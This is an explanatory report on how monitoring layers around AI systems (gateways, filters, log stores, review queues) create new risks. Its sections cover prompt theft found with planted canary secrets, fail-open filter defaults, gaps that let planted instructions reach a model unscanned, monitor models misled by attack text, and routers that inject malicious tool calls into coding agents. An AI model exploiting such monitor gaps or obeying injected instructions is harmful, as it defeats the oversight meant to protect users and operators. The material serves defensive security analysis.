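# When monitoring an AI system adds risk: the oversight layer as an attack surface and point of failure

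## What an oversight layer is, and what it can see, change and stop

An oversight layer is everything an organisation adds around an AI system to watch, filter, record or stop what it does, including the people who do this work. In a company that uses AI models, it usually consists of a server that all requests to the models pass through, programs that check the text going in and coming out, a store of past conversations, and staff who review doubtful cases. Companies install these parts to reduce harm. A filter can keep a customer's card number from reaching an outside supplier, and a log lets investigators reconstruct what went wrong. But each part also handles confidential text, holds passwords, can break down, and changes how the people around it behave. A new safeguard can therefore lower one risk and raise another, so the important measure is total risk, the expected harm from the AI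 system and its oversight layer together.

Safety engineers rank protective measures by how reliable they are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the usual order as inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. Guards rank below safe design because even a good guard can fail, and people can get round it. Ziosi and colleagues class monitoring as detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction, so it has the further weakness that it helps only if a flag reliably leads to action, such as a human review, an access restriction or a rollback.

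### The path of one request

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer complaints by email and issue refunds. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. When a customer writes about a broken kettle, the agent assembles a request for the model: the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, a photo of the kettle, definitions of the tools the model may call, and the result of an order database look-up, which includes the customer's name and address. Encryption protects the request as it travels between machines, but a machine must decrypt the text to inspect it.

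The bundle first reaches the gateway, a server that handles all requests to AI models and can log, filter, route and bill them. LiteLLM is a gateway with detailed public documentation. The gateway receives the whole bundle in readable form, along with the caller's identity, down to user and team. It can rewrite the request, refuse it or send it to a different model. It also holds keys. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Guardrails* refers to one key for the model provider and a separate key for each outside filter, so whoever controls the gateway can use the company's accounts with all of these suppliers. If the gateway stops, every agent behind it immediately loses access to its model.

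The request then goes to the input filter, which, according to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, can receive the texts, images, tool definitions, any tool calls and the full list of messages. The filter returns the content, edited or unedited, or raises an error, which blocks the request. It can leave the judging to a moderation service, which is a monitor run by an outside firm. In the documentation's sample code, the filter sends each text to the service's address using its own key, waits up to five seconds, and puts whatever replacement text comes back into the request. The service's reply therefore determines what the model reads.

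A filter may not check everything it receives. Fiddler's filter for this gateway scans texts and the arguments of tool calls. It also accepts tool definitions, images, headers and metadata but never scans them, so the photo of the kettle passes unexamined. Operators can also create gaps deliberately. LiteLLM lets them exempt the results of tool calls from scanning, so anything an attacker has planted in the order database can reach the model unscanned. Operators can have good reasons for such exemptions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Desktop application sends a long system prompt with every request, and a strict filter against prompt attacks can block the request even when the user's own words are harmless.

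What a filter can stop also depends on when it runs. A filter that runs before the model call can mask a card number that the customer pasted into the email. LiteLLM can also run the check in parallel with the model call, which saves time. The filter can still block the reply, because the gateway withholds it until the check finishes, but by then the gateway may already have sent the card number to the provider.

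The model's provider can read whatever the filter lets through and may run its own monitors. Microsoft, for example, passes both prompts and answers on its Azure OpenAI Service through a set of classification models. Because the provider controls the model's answers, it can influence everything the agent does next. It has no key to the retailer's order database unless someone has pasted one into a prompt. If the provider goes down, the agent stops unless the gateway can route requests to another provider.

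An output filter reads the model's answer on its way back. In a chatbot the answer is prose, but an agent's answer can also include tool calls, which are structured commands for the agent's software. Here, the command is to refund 30 euros to a certain account. LiteLLM lets a filter edit these commands in place, so a fault or an intruder in the output filter could change the amount or the account even if the model answered correctly. Like the input filter, the output filter may hold a key to an outside service.

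Many applications display an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, so an output filter may act too late. In LiteLLM, a custom output check on a streamed answer ordinarily runs on the complete text after the user has received all of it, which means it can log a violation but not prevent it. Some built-in filters instead hold back the whole answer by default until it has passed, so the user waits longer for the first word. Two companies that both report having an output filter may therefore have quite different protection.

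The log store keeps prompts, answers and the monitors' verdicts. It holds a customer's address for as long as the retention rule allows, whereas a filter handles it only for a moment. The log store can't change or stop a live request, but someone who can edit it can change what investigators later believe. It may need few keys of its own, but it accumulates any password that a user or a tool has put into a prompt. When the log store stops working, the agent usually carries on, and nobody can later reconstruct what the agent did during the outage.

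The last part of the layer is the human review queue, where flagged cases wait. Reviewers need readable text, often the whole conversation, to judge whether the complaint about the kettle is fraudulent. Depending on the company, they can release a blocked answer, suspend a customer or switch the agent off. They do this through accounts whose passwords an attacker can steal. German researchers have drawn up a threat model specifically for human oversight. If the reviewers stop working, the queue grows. The harm depends on whether flagged refunds wait for a decision or go out in the meantime.

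### How monitors break

A monitor is inline if each request must go through it before continuing, and passive if it receives a copy of the traffic and cannot hold it up. The two filters in the kettle example are inline, at least when the answers aren't streamed. LiteLLM's log-only mode is passive because the scan runs in the background after the call has finished. It adds no delay and records what it would have blocked. If a passive monitor crashes, the agent keeps working, but the monitor can report a fraudulent refund only after the refund has gone out.

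Passive monitoring can also have gaps that are easy to miss. When LiteLLM's log-only scan flags a request that it would otherwise have blocked, the request still reaches the model, but by default LiteLLM skips the scan of the answer. The conversations that look worst therefore get one scan instead of two, unless someone changes the setting.

The operator of an inline monitor must decide whether it should fail open, letting traffic through unchecked when it breaks down, or fail closed, stopping all traffic. Defaults differ even among filters that work with the same gateway. According to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, that filter has a 30-second time limit and fails open by default. PromptGuard, another outside filter that LiteLLM supports, fails closed. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a switch for either behaviour. Its fail-open setting applies only when the service is unreachable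 or returns an invalid response, so a verdict to block still blocks. In the sample filter in the gateway's documentation, a timeout raises an error and an error blocks the call, so a company that copied the code as written would apparently get a filter that fails closed, perhaps without realising it until an outage.

An attacker who can overload the filter can switch off the checking if it fails open, or stop the business if it fails closed. For small refunds, the retailer may well prefer a few frauds to a day of unanswered customers, but the trade-off is different for an agent that orders drugs in a hospital.

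### Four ways to cause harm

Security engineers commonly judge a system by three aims. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to the data can read it, integrity means that nobody alters data or commands without authority, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Theft of data, for instance from the log store, is a failure of confidentiality. A compromised monitor, meaning one that an attacker controls, breaks integrity when the attacker uses it to rewrite traffic, and very often breaks confidentiality too. An outage or a wave of wrongful blocks is a failure of availability.

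False assurance, the fourth way, falls outside this scheme. It means having more confidence in a system's safety than its safeguards justify. Even when every component runs as designed and there is no intruder, a manager may raise the agent's refund limit because "there is a filter". Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that if an attacker can reverse a fix made inside a model, the fix risks creating "unjustified confidence" and so leading companies to deploy systems that nobody has made durably safer. False assurance causes harm through a human decision, which makes it the hardest of the four to trace afterwards.

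The oversight layer also enlarges the attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could enter or influence a system. An agent that talks directly to a model provider exposes one connection and one key on that side. The retailer's version adds the gateway's administrator account, the moderation services, the log store and the reviewers. Some monitors can also be misled by the text they check. The catalogue in LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* includes a filter that uses a second language model to score each request or answer from 0 to 100 and can block those below a threshold. An attacker can try to mislead this second model with the same text they wrote to mislead the agent.

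Without a gateway, a company with forty agents may have forty copies of the provider's key, one in each agent's program. A gateway can reduce these to one copy, but it also becomes a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown alone stops or exposes the whole system.

### Perrow's argument and the Fermi 1 reactor

The idea that safeguards can cause accidents is much older than AI monitoring. Its best-known statement is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which deals with nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works and argues that typical precautions add complexity and so may help create new kinds of accident. Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. A tightly coupled system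 has no slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, small failures in a system with both properties will occasionally combine to defeat the safeguards, so accidents are rare but inevitable.

The article's main case is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half the core melted in 1979. Four failures combined, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), drew the lesson for regulators that adding safety devices does not simply add safety, because each new device interacts with other parts of the plant.

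A safety device started the accident at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, whereas at Three Mile Island a safety device was one of several failures. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that, late in the design of Fermi 1, someone raised the possibility that a melting core would collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction there. The engineers fitted cone-shaped guides to spread the molten fuel and covered them with thin liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point. In 1966 two of the six liners came loose, and the flow of sodium carried them upwards. Later calculations and experiments, reported in *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013), found that they blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant flow through two fuel assemblies. Nearly 40 per cent of one assembly melted and about a quarter of the other.

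Other safety equipment in the same reactor worked. Temperature sensors had shown some fuel running hot in June and again in August, but workers suspected the sensors and moved fuel around to test them. In October the radiation monitors raised the alarm and the operators shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Fermi* records no abnormal release to the environment and a restart three years and nine months later. The owners removed the guides after concluding that they served no useful safety function. The case against the liners is unusually clear, because they added a new way to melt the core and, on the later analysis, brought no benefit, but it does not extend to radiation monitors.

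Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's reasoning but reject his pessimism. They argue that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooks ways to simplify a system, such as removing a hazard, replacing a dangerous material or loosening the links between parts. For example, if the retailer's payment system caps refunds, no filter has to catch a large one. A monitor that works on a copy of the traffic is more loosely coupled than one in its path, and a moderation service that receives only the customer's message holds less data that could leak. Perrow's argument is a good reason to look for new failure paths whenever someone adds a monitor, but it cannot show on its own whether a given monitor does more harm than good.

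### Three grades of evidence

Incidents bear on that question with different force, depending on where they happened.

Direct evidence comes from incidents involving components installed to oversee AI, such as a filter that leaked the prompts it checked or a reviewer who sold conversations. Such an incident proves that the harm can happen and usually shows how, but it is little evidence of how often the harm happens. *Accidents, Normal* points out that investigators study plants that had an accident but not those with the same faults and no accident. The problem is worse for AI because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, reporting outside the European Union is largely voluntary and developers' own failures are under-represented. Incident reports also don't count the attacks that the same monitor previously stopped.

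Same-position evidence comes from components that sit where a monitor would but serve another purpose, such as routing or billing. A gateway that only routes requests can read the same prompts and hold the same provider keys as one that filters them, so a break-in shows fairly accurately what an attacker gains from that position. It does not show that oversight created the danger, because the company might have bought the gateway even without wanting oversight. LiteLLM both routes and filters, so whether a breach there counts as direct or same-position evidence depends on what the victim used it for.

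Security monitoring products outside AI, such as antivirus programs and log collectors on office computers, have a longer history and far more installations than AI oversight layers, so they give a better idea of how large a failure can become. The analogy holds only as far as an oversight layer's privileges match theirs. A program with deep access to the operating system can stop a computer from starting, which a text filter running as a separate web service ordinarily cannot do, however badly it fails.

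## Stored prompts and logs as a target for theft

The log store is usually the most valuable part of an oversight layer to a thief, because it brings together data that used to be scattered. Before the retailer installs any monitoring, the details of the broken-kettle case are in separate places, each with its own access controls: the customer's address is in the order database, the complaint is in a mailbox, and the database password is in a configuration file. The agent brings some of these details together for a few seconds when it assembles a request. A log of full requests keeps them together, along with the model's answers and the result of every tool call, so a thief may need to break into only the log store to get them.

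Companies that monitor AI systems have good reasons to store whole conversations for a long time. If an attacker hides an instruction in an order note, an investigator can make sense of the resulting refund only by reading both the note and the tool call. A fraudster may also spread an attack over fifty harmless-looking emails, and complaints often arrive weeks after the event.

Those conversations often contain more than the company expects. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, prompts frequently include source code, internal messages, customer details and passwords. Secrets also collect easily in other bulk text. For *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey's team searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003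 datasets. The count doesn't measure how common passwords are in prompt logs, but the people who uploaded the datasets presumably didn't mean to publish working credentials.

Logs can also leak without being stolen. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Nobody has confirmed that anyone with bad intentions looked inside.

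### How long providers keep prompts

Even if the retailer keeps no logs of its own, its model provider probably does. In 2025, according to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default kept logs for up to 30 days to detect misuse of its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. Google's terms for the Gemini API set a period of 55 days. Anthropic could keep conversations that its monitors had flagged as violations for up to two years, and the monitors' scores for up to seven. Authorised staff could read suspicious conversations. Microsoft, for instance, described human review of flagged prompts on its Azure service and let approved customers opt out. Providers revise such terms often, so these figures show the usual range but may not match a current contract.

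Companies with terms like Anthropic's keep text longest when a monitor finds it suspicious. Some of that text comes from criminals, and some from novelists, security researchers and people in distress whom the monitor misjudged. A false alarm that extends a conversation's storage from 30 days to two years exposes it to theft for about 24 times as long.

Customers with sensitive data can ask for zero data retention, a supplier's promise not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. Ordinary deletion periods give less certainty because a court can override them. In May 2025, a US court hearing a New York Times copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September.

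### What the EU AI Act requires

European law also sets a minimum retention period for logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people recognise dangerous situations, track the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both retention rules apply unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

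The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk systems. The digital omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the start to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the latest date is 2 August 2028.

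The duties are narrower than companies sometimes assume. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. For systems that do, Article 12 requires logs of events, but generally not the full text of every prompt. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. A recruitment firm could therefore record the time of each decision, the model version, the outcome and the reviewer's name, and store the applicants' letters separately with a shorter retention limit. Whether that record is detailed enough depends on what investigators would need to recognise a dangerous situation.

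### The Dragos experiment

The most informative evidence on stolen prompts comes from *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Moore's team at Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, hid canary tokens (secrets planted as bait) in about two million prompts, which it sent to widely used AI services between July and November 2026.

The bait included keys to accounts on AWS (Amazon's cloud service), passwords for remote log-in, private web links and references to private code repositories. Dragos put each secret in only one prompt to one provider. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that recorded everything a visitor did. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, when someone used a key, Dragos could trace it to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

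Any use of a planted secret showed that a person or program had read the prompt, but some uses are stronger evidence of theft than others. A visit to a link is weak evidence because an automatic safety check or search function might have opened it. Some scanning tools also test whether a key works. But the visitors to the AWS accounts listed stored files, searched for more passwords and tried to create new users so that they could come back later, actions that serve no purpose in a safety check.

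*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Dragos used planted secrets to discover that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host AI models. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took about 200 AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, and they captured every request that Dragos sent to that provider in those periods. They tried some keys within hours and sent tens of thousands of commands to AWS. One key that Dragos planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later. Secrets from two of the providers turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker had apparently broken into both. The providers also handled real customers' requests, and Dragos considers it almost certain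 that the attackers copied those too.

The largest breach may not have involved stored logs. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, though KBY Technologies points out that nobody has confirmed this. If Dragos is right, a shorter retention period would not have protected any of those requests. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention flag. The provider may have stored them despite promising not to, or the attacker may have read them in transit.

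One marketplace for AI computing sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some resellers offered models very cheaply, switched on the ordinary request log and read the prompts that came in, so they didn't need to break into anything. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one person in France, on a home internet connection, took passwords from two prompts and typed log-in attempts by hand. The same person also tested a key that had come through a different router, which was quietly passing some of its traffic to the marketplace. That router's customers had no way of knowing that a stranger was logging their prompts.

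The three breaches are indirect evidence about oversight. The attackers were inside companies that run models, which are in the same position as a monitor but are not monitors themselves. The resellers' case comes closer, because they abused the kind of logging function that operators use to watch their systems. Three is a minimum, because the experiment can't detect a thief who copies prompts without trying the secrets. Dragos tested popular services rather than a random sample, so the count doesn't give a rate for the industry.

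### MiniMax's security monitor

In one finding that directly concerns a monitor, the systems of a Chinese AI laboratory opened the private links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention. Dragos did not name the laboratory in its report. A week later, Dragos identified MiniMax as the company whose systems had exposed users' confidential data, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

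*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, summarises an explanation that MiniMax published. MiniMax's security monitoring system had extracted web links from some requests, including some that carried the zero-data-retention flag. It stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes where it had confirmed the problem, and deleted the recorded links. It said it had logged only links and internet addresses, and had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders in the requests it checked.

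By the company's own account, a tool installed for security did what customers had paid or asked to avoid. This is direct evidence that a monitor can store very little and still store something sensitive. A private link often works like a password, since anyone who has it can open the document. Opening a link can also do damage, for instance by using up a single-use sign-in link.

Dragos's observations could also have a less innocent explanation. Twenty-four days after one prompt, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. A security log containing just the links would also have supplied the missing characters, so the episode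 fits MiniMax's account if the people in the chat were investigating Dragos's complaint. But a program on another cloud service tried to copy private code repositories, and only for MiniMax's models. It is harder to see why a link checker would do that.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many outside providers, had let customers choose endpoints (addresses at which one provider offers one model) with zero data retention. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. It had also notified all customers who might be affected. The tests had shown no break-in at OpenRouter itself.

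The company did not name the three providers, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three with the breaches. OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Providers must pass validation before their endpoints regain the status. Before these changes, OpenRouter had evidently been offering a privacy guarantee that it could not fully check, a case of false assurance. Customers who chose a zero-data-retention endpoint may well have sent it more sensitive material than they would have elsewhere.

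A customer's contract with the gateway also covers only the first company that receives a prompt, though every later company on the route can read the whole prompt. Novita, one of the providers, confirmed that a routing error had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own service, where outsiders may have read or stored them.

### The stored samples at Together AI

The clearest recent case of prompt theft happened at Together AI, which runs other developers' models for paying customers. The company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mainly on four days in June and July 2026, and put them in a private repository on Hugging Face. One of its AI coding agents then published code on GitHub that contained a credential for that repository. Together AI's automatic scanner found the credential and the company withdrew the code, but someone had already used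 the credential to download the samples.

The intruder searched the prompts for passwords and tested the ones they found. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), citing Together AI's statement of 21 November, reported that five of these belonged to Dragos. Together AI was still examining whether the samples had contained real passwords. It said it had no reason to believe the intruder had passed the data on, and understood that the samples had since been deleted. Afterwards it switched to credentials that expire quickly or give only limited access. It also began checking all proposed code changes for passwords, tightened its rules for coding agents and made zero data retention the default for new accounts.

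The case counts as same-position evidence because a store of prompts kept for misuse investigations would have the same contents as the samples Together AI kept for testing, and could leak in the same way. The company had collected only samples, on a handful of days, and kept them in a private place. This limited the number of victims but did not protect customers whose passwords were in the samples.

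*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a different kind of breach at Phala, another provider. An attacker took over a server that Phala had put into service without its full protections and could read requests as the server processed them, so a provider that stored nothing would have been just as exposed.

### Discord and Verkada

A breach at the chat platform Discord shows the risk of safety measures that require people to hand over sensitive material. In October 2025 Discord announced that an attacker had got into its customer support system through an outside contractor. Photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users may have been exposed. Many of these users had sent in a passport or driving licence to dispute a decision about their age. The age check was meant to protect children, but its appeals process collected documents that an identity thief would want. Review queues in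 AI oversight create a similar risk, because a customer who wants to overturn a wrongful block may have to supply more personal information than the agent ever needed.

Verkada, a Californian company, stores and transmits video from its customers' security cameras. In March 2021 intruders entered through a server that its support staff used and obtained credentials that let them bypass the normal access checks. Bloomberg reported that they could reach about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals, jails and schools. Verkada's own investigation found that they had access for about two days and viewed footage from fewer than 100 customers. One stolen account gave the intruders access to more footage than they had time to view.

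The Verkada breach belongs to the third grade of evidence, security monitoring outside AI. The Discord breach fits there only loosely because an age check isn't a security monitor. In both, support staff's access to the data was broad enough for an intruder to collect many people's records at once. That weakness isn't specific to cameras or passports, and an AI log store with a convenient search page for investigators has it too.

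### Keeping less, and what investigators lose

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a purpose requires. Its simplest form is deleting data sooner, which limits a quick theft much more than a long, unnoticed intrusion. Suppose a company logs 10,000 conversations a day. A thief who copies the store once gets 300,000 conversations if the company keeps logs for 30 days and 70,000 if it keeps them for seven. A thief who stays for 110 days also collects each new day's conversations, for a total of about 1.4 million under the 30-day rule and 1.17 million under the seven-day rule. Cutting retention by about three-quarters would therefore reduce the longer theft by only about a sixth.

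Deleting logs quickly also prevents investigators from examining older cases. Together AI published its statement 130 days after the last of the four main collection dates. A company with a 30-day limit would have had no relevant text left to read by then, and could not have told customers which passwords to replace. One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep those connected with an open investigation, although this again leaves the most sensitive text in the store for the longest time.

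Redaction removes secrets before the log store receives the text. Programs recognise card numbers and AWS keys fairly easily because these have a fixed format. They have more trouble with a password in the middle of a sentence, and no pattern can identify a trade secret. The MiniMax case shows that private links need to be removed too. Redaction may also hide the evidence investigators need. If the kettle agent sends refunds to a fraudster's bank account and every account number in the log is blacked out, investigators cannot see from the log that forty refunds went to the same account.

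A company can recover some of this with a keyed hash, a short code that a program calculates from the account number and a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so an investigator can see that forty refunds share an account without seeing the account number. The company must keep the key away from the logs, because a thief who had both could try possible account numbers until the codes matched. The method can't help an investigator who needs to understand an unfamiliar attack from its wording.

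If a company samples conversations, storing each one with probability p, it has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of storing at least one request from an attack with n requests. At a sampling rate of 1 per cent, the chance is 63 per cent for an attack with 100 requests, over 99 per cent for one with 500, and just 1 per cent for a single fraudulent refund. Sampling therefore suits quality checks and the study of repeated abuse. If an agent can cause serious harm in one step, the company needs a record of every such step, though it can keep a full record of tool calls and sample the surrounding prose.

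Encrypting stored prompts and logs with separate keys preserves all the evidence while making it harder to read. A single key for the whole store protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not if an intruder logs in as an investigator, because the system decrypts the text for anyone with the right account. A company can instead use a different key for each customer and each week, keep the keys in another system, and require a second person to approve their release. One stolen password then exposes a few conversations instead of all of them. Destroying a key also makes every copy of the text encrypted with it unreadable, including copies in backups.

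Encrypting logs under separate keys makes investigations slower and limits what can be searched. An investigator who suspects that one fraudster is attacking many customers has to ask for many keys, and can't simply search the whole store for a phrase. Losing a key destroys evidence, and the system that holds the keys becomes a new target. This kind of encryption also doesn't protect the readable text at the gateway, and attackers can enter through the gateway's own software, as the compromises of LiteLLM have shown.

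### The case for keeping records

However, the three breached providers had not noticed anything, and a company that deletes all its records may also delete the evidence of a break-in. Records also help after a breach is discovered. Phala could tell its customers that the risk was limited to one model, used through OpenRouter, between 00:00 UTC on 21 October and 05:35 UTC on 8 November. Anyone who had used that model in those 18 days knew which passwords to replace. Novita gave no dates, so its customers have to guess which of their passwords were exposed.

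This argument is strong, but it justifies keeping some records much more than others. To notice a break-in, a provider needs to know who connected to its servers, which credential opened the store and how much data left. To define the affected period, it needs the time and route of each request. It doesn't need the text of the prompts for either task, though it does need the full text to find out how a user misused the system or why an agent went wrong. A company can therefore keep its access records for a year and its conversations for a week, and lose little of its ability to detect theft.

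Access logs can also fail, so an organisation that relies on them needs a way to detect missing entries. In November 2025 OpenAI set a configuration value wrongly while splitting a service into smaller ones, after which some of the audit logs for its API platform disappeared. An unrelated fault disrupted the alarm that should have caught the problem, and the company had no alert for a drop in the number of log entries. It opened an incident only on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the gap.

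Dragos's bait is an easy supplement, because it can reveal a theft without storing any real customer's data. The retailer could put an invented customer into its log store, with a working key to an empty account, and treat any use of the key as evidence of theft. Dragos recommends that developers also plant such secrets in the prompts they send to providers. However, this bait would miss a thief who wants only names and addresses and so has no reason to try the key.

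## Gateways that can read and rewrite all traffic

A company that stores no prompts still has to trust its gateway. Someone who controls the gateway can see what the retailer's agent is doing and change what it does next, while someone who steals a log store only learns what the agent has already done.

### Two encrypted connections with a gap between them

TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in a web address, normally encrypts web traffic. If the retailer's agent contacts its model provider directly, the provider's server presents a certificate, a signed document that shows whose server it is. The two machines then agree on keys that nobody else has, so the machines that carry the traffic between them can't read its contents.

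A gateway can read this traffic without breaking the encryption. The retailer's engineers enter the gateway's address in the agent's settings in place of the provider's, so the agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway then decrypts the request, checks the agent's credential and picks one of the provider accounts it manages. It attaches that account's key, opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider and forwards the request. When the answer arrives, the gateway decrypts it, records the usage for billing and encrypts it again for the agent. Inside the gateway, the prompt, any passwords in it and the tool calls in the answer are plain text. The agent can't tell whether it has received the provider's exact answer.

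Corporate inspection products do much the same without anyone changing an address. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) explains how. An administrator installs an extra root certificate on the company's computers, which makes them accept any certificate that the inspection product signs. When an employee opens a website, the product intercepts the connection and presents the browser with a certificate it has generated for that site. It then decrypts the traffic, inspects it and opens its own connection to the real site. The employee probably won't notice without examining the certificate by hand.

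### A changed answer becomes an action

If a gateway alters a chatbot's answer, a person reads the false text and may doubt it. An agent's software carries out the tool calls it receives, so an altered refund call can send the money to the wrong account even if the accompanying text still promises it to the customer. Coding agents are more exposed because their tools run commands and install software on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. A single altered command can let an attacker take over the machine.

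In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents block malicious tool calls inserted by a router, another name for a gateway. They placed the router between four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and their models. They wrote 400 malicious calls, which stole private data or planted bugs or untrustworthy software packages. Using recorded sessions from three real programming tasks, they inserted one call into each run, for 1,200 runs per configuration. The agents blocked none of the malicious calls.

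More cautious settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to limit the agent to reading files, but it relies on instructions to the model, and the malicious call came from the router. Other settings add an automatic review of each action, but the agents sent their review requests through the same router, so the review depended on the compromised system.

Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one, so their result doesn't show what an attentive user would catch. But users would have had little reason to be suspicious, because the job would usually have been completed as normal. In a separate test with the simplest kind of tampering, Claude Code's success rate on its real task fell by less than one percentage point with two of the models and by about seven points with the other two.

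### The 428 routers

Fu and colleagues built their own malicious router, while Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for real ones. They bought access to 28 routers from shops on Shopify and on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how Liu's team tested the routers. The team opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an environment isolated so that damage cannot spread. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had changed a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package. The team also planted AWS keys, as Dragos later did, and counted a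 key as misused only when somebody used it.

One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen routers used the planted AWS keys, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than 50 dollars. Fu and colleagues, among others, report that 18 routers misused credentials, probably because they add the wallet theft to the 17.

About 2 per cent of the routers tampered with commands and 4 per cent misused AWS keys. Both figures are minimums for this sample. Two of the nine tampering routers did so only in particular circumstances, so the test may have missed others like them, and planted keys have the same limitation here as in the Dragos experiment. But the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded routers made for large companies. It is also too small to show whether paying for a router makes it safer, because one case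 in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 per cent.

A request sent through a router may pass through several companies before it reaches the model. In an example Crosley takes from Liu and colleagues, a developer buys access from a Taobao reseller, who buys from a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company running the model. Any of these four can read and alter the message.

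Liu's team set up poorly secured relay servers as decoys to see how easily outsiders enter such chains. Strangers found them and began sending other people's traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), and the traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking its user. An attacker in control of the relays could have taken over several hundred sessions by changing one command in each.

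*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer and smaller study, confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 responses from 20 relays (its term for such routers) that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. However, even if 2.1 per cent of all relays tampered, as in Liu's sample, a random group of 20 would contain no tampering relay about 65 per cent of the time. Wu's team also sent single, harmless requests without credentials or tools, and such requests would not trigger an attack aimed at working agents.

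They did find less obvious faults. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, but this didn't recur when the team repeated the tests. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one of these charged for the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues don't accuse anyone of malice, since a relay may have ordinary reasons to add its own text to each request. Even so, the model would be receiving instructions its user had never seen.

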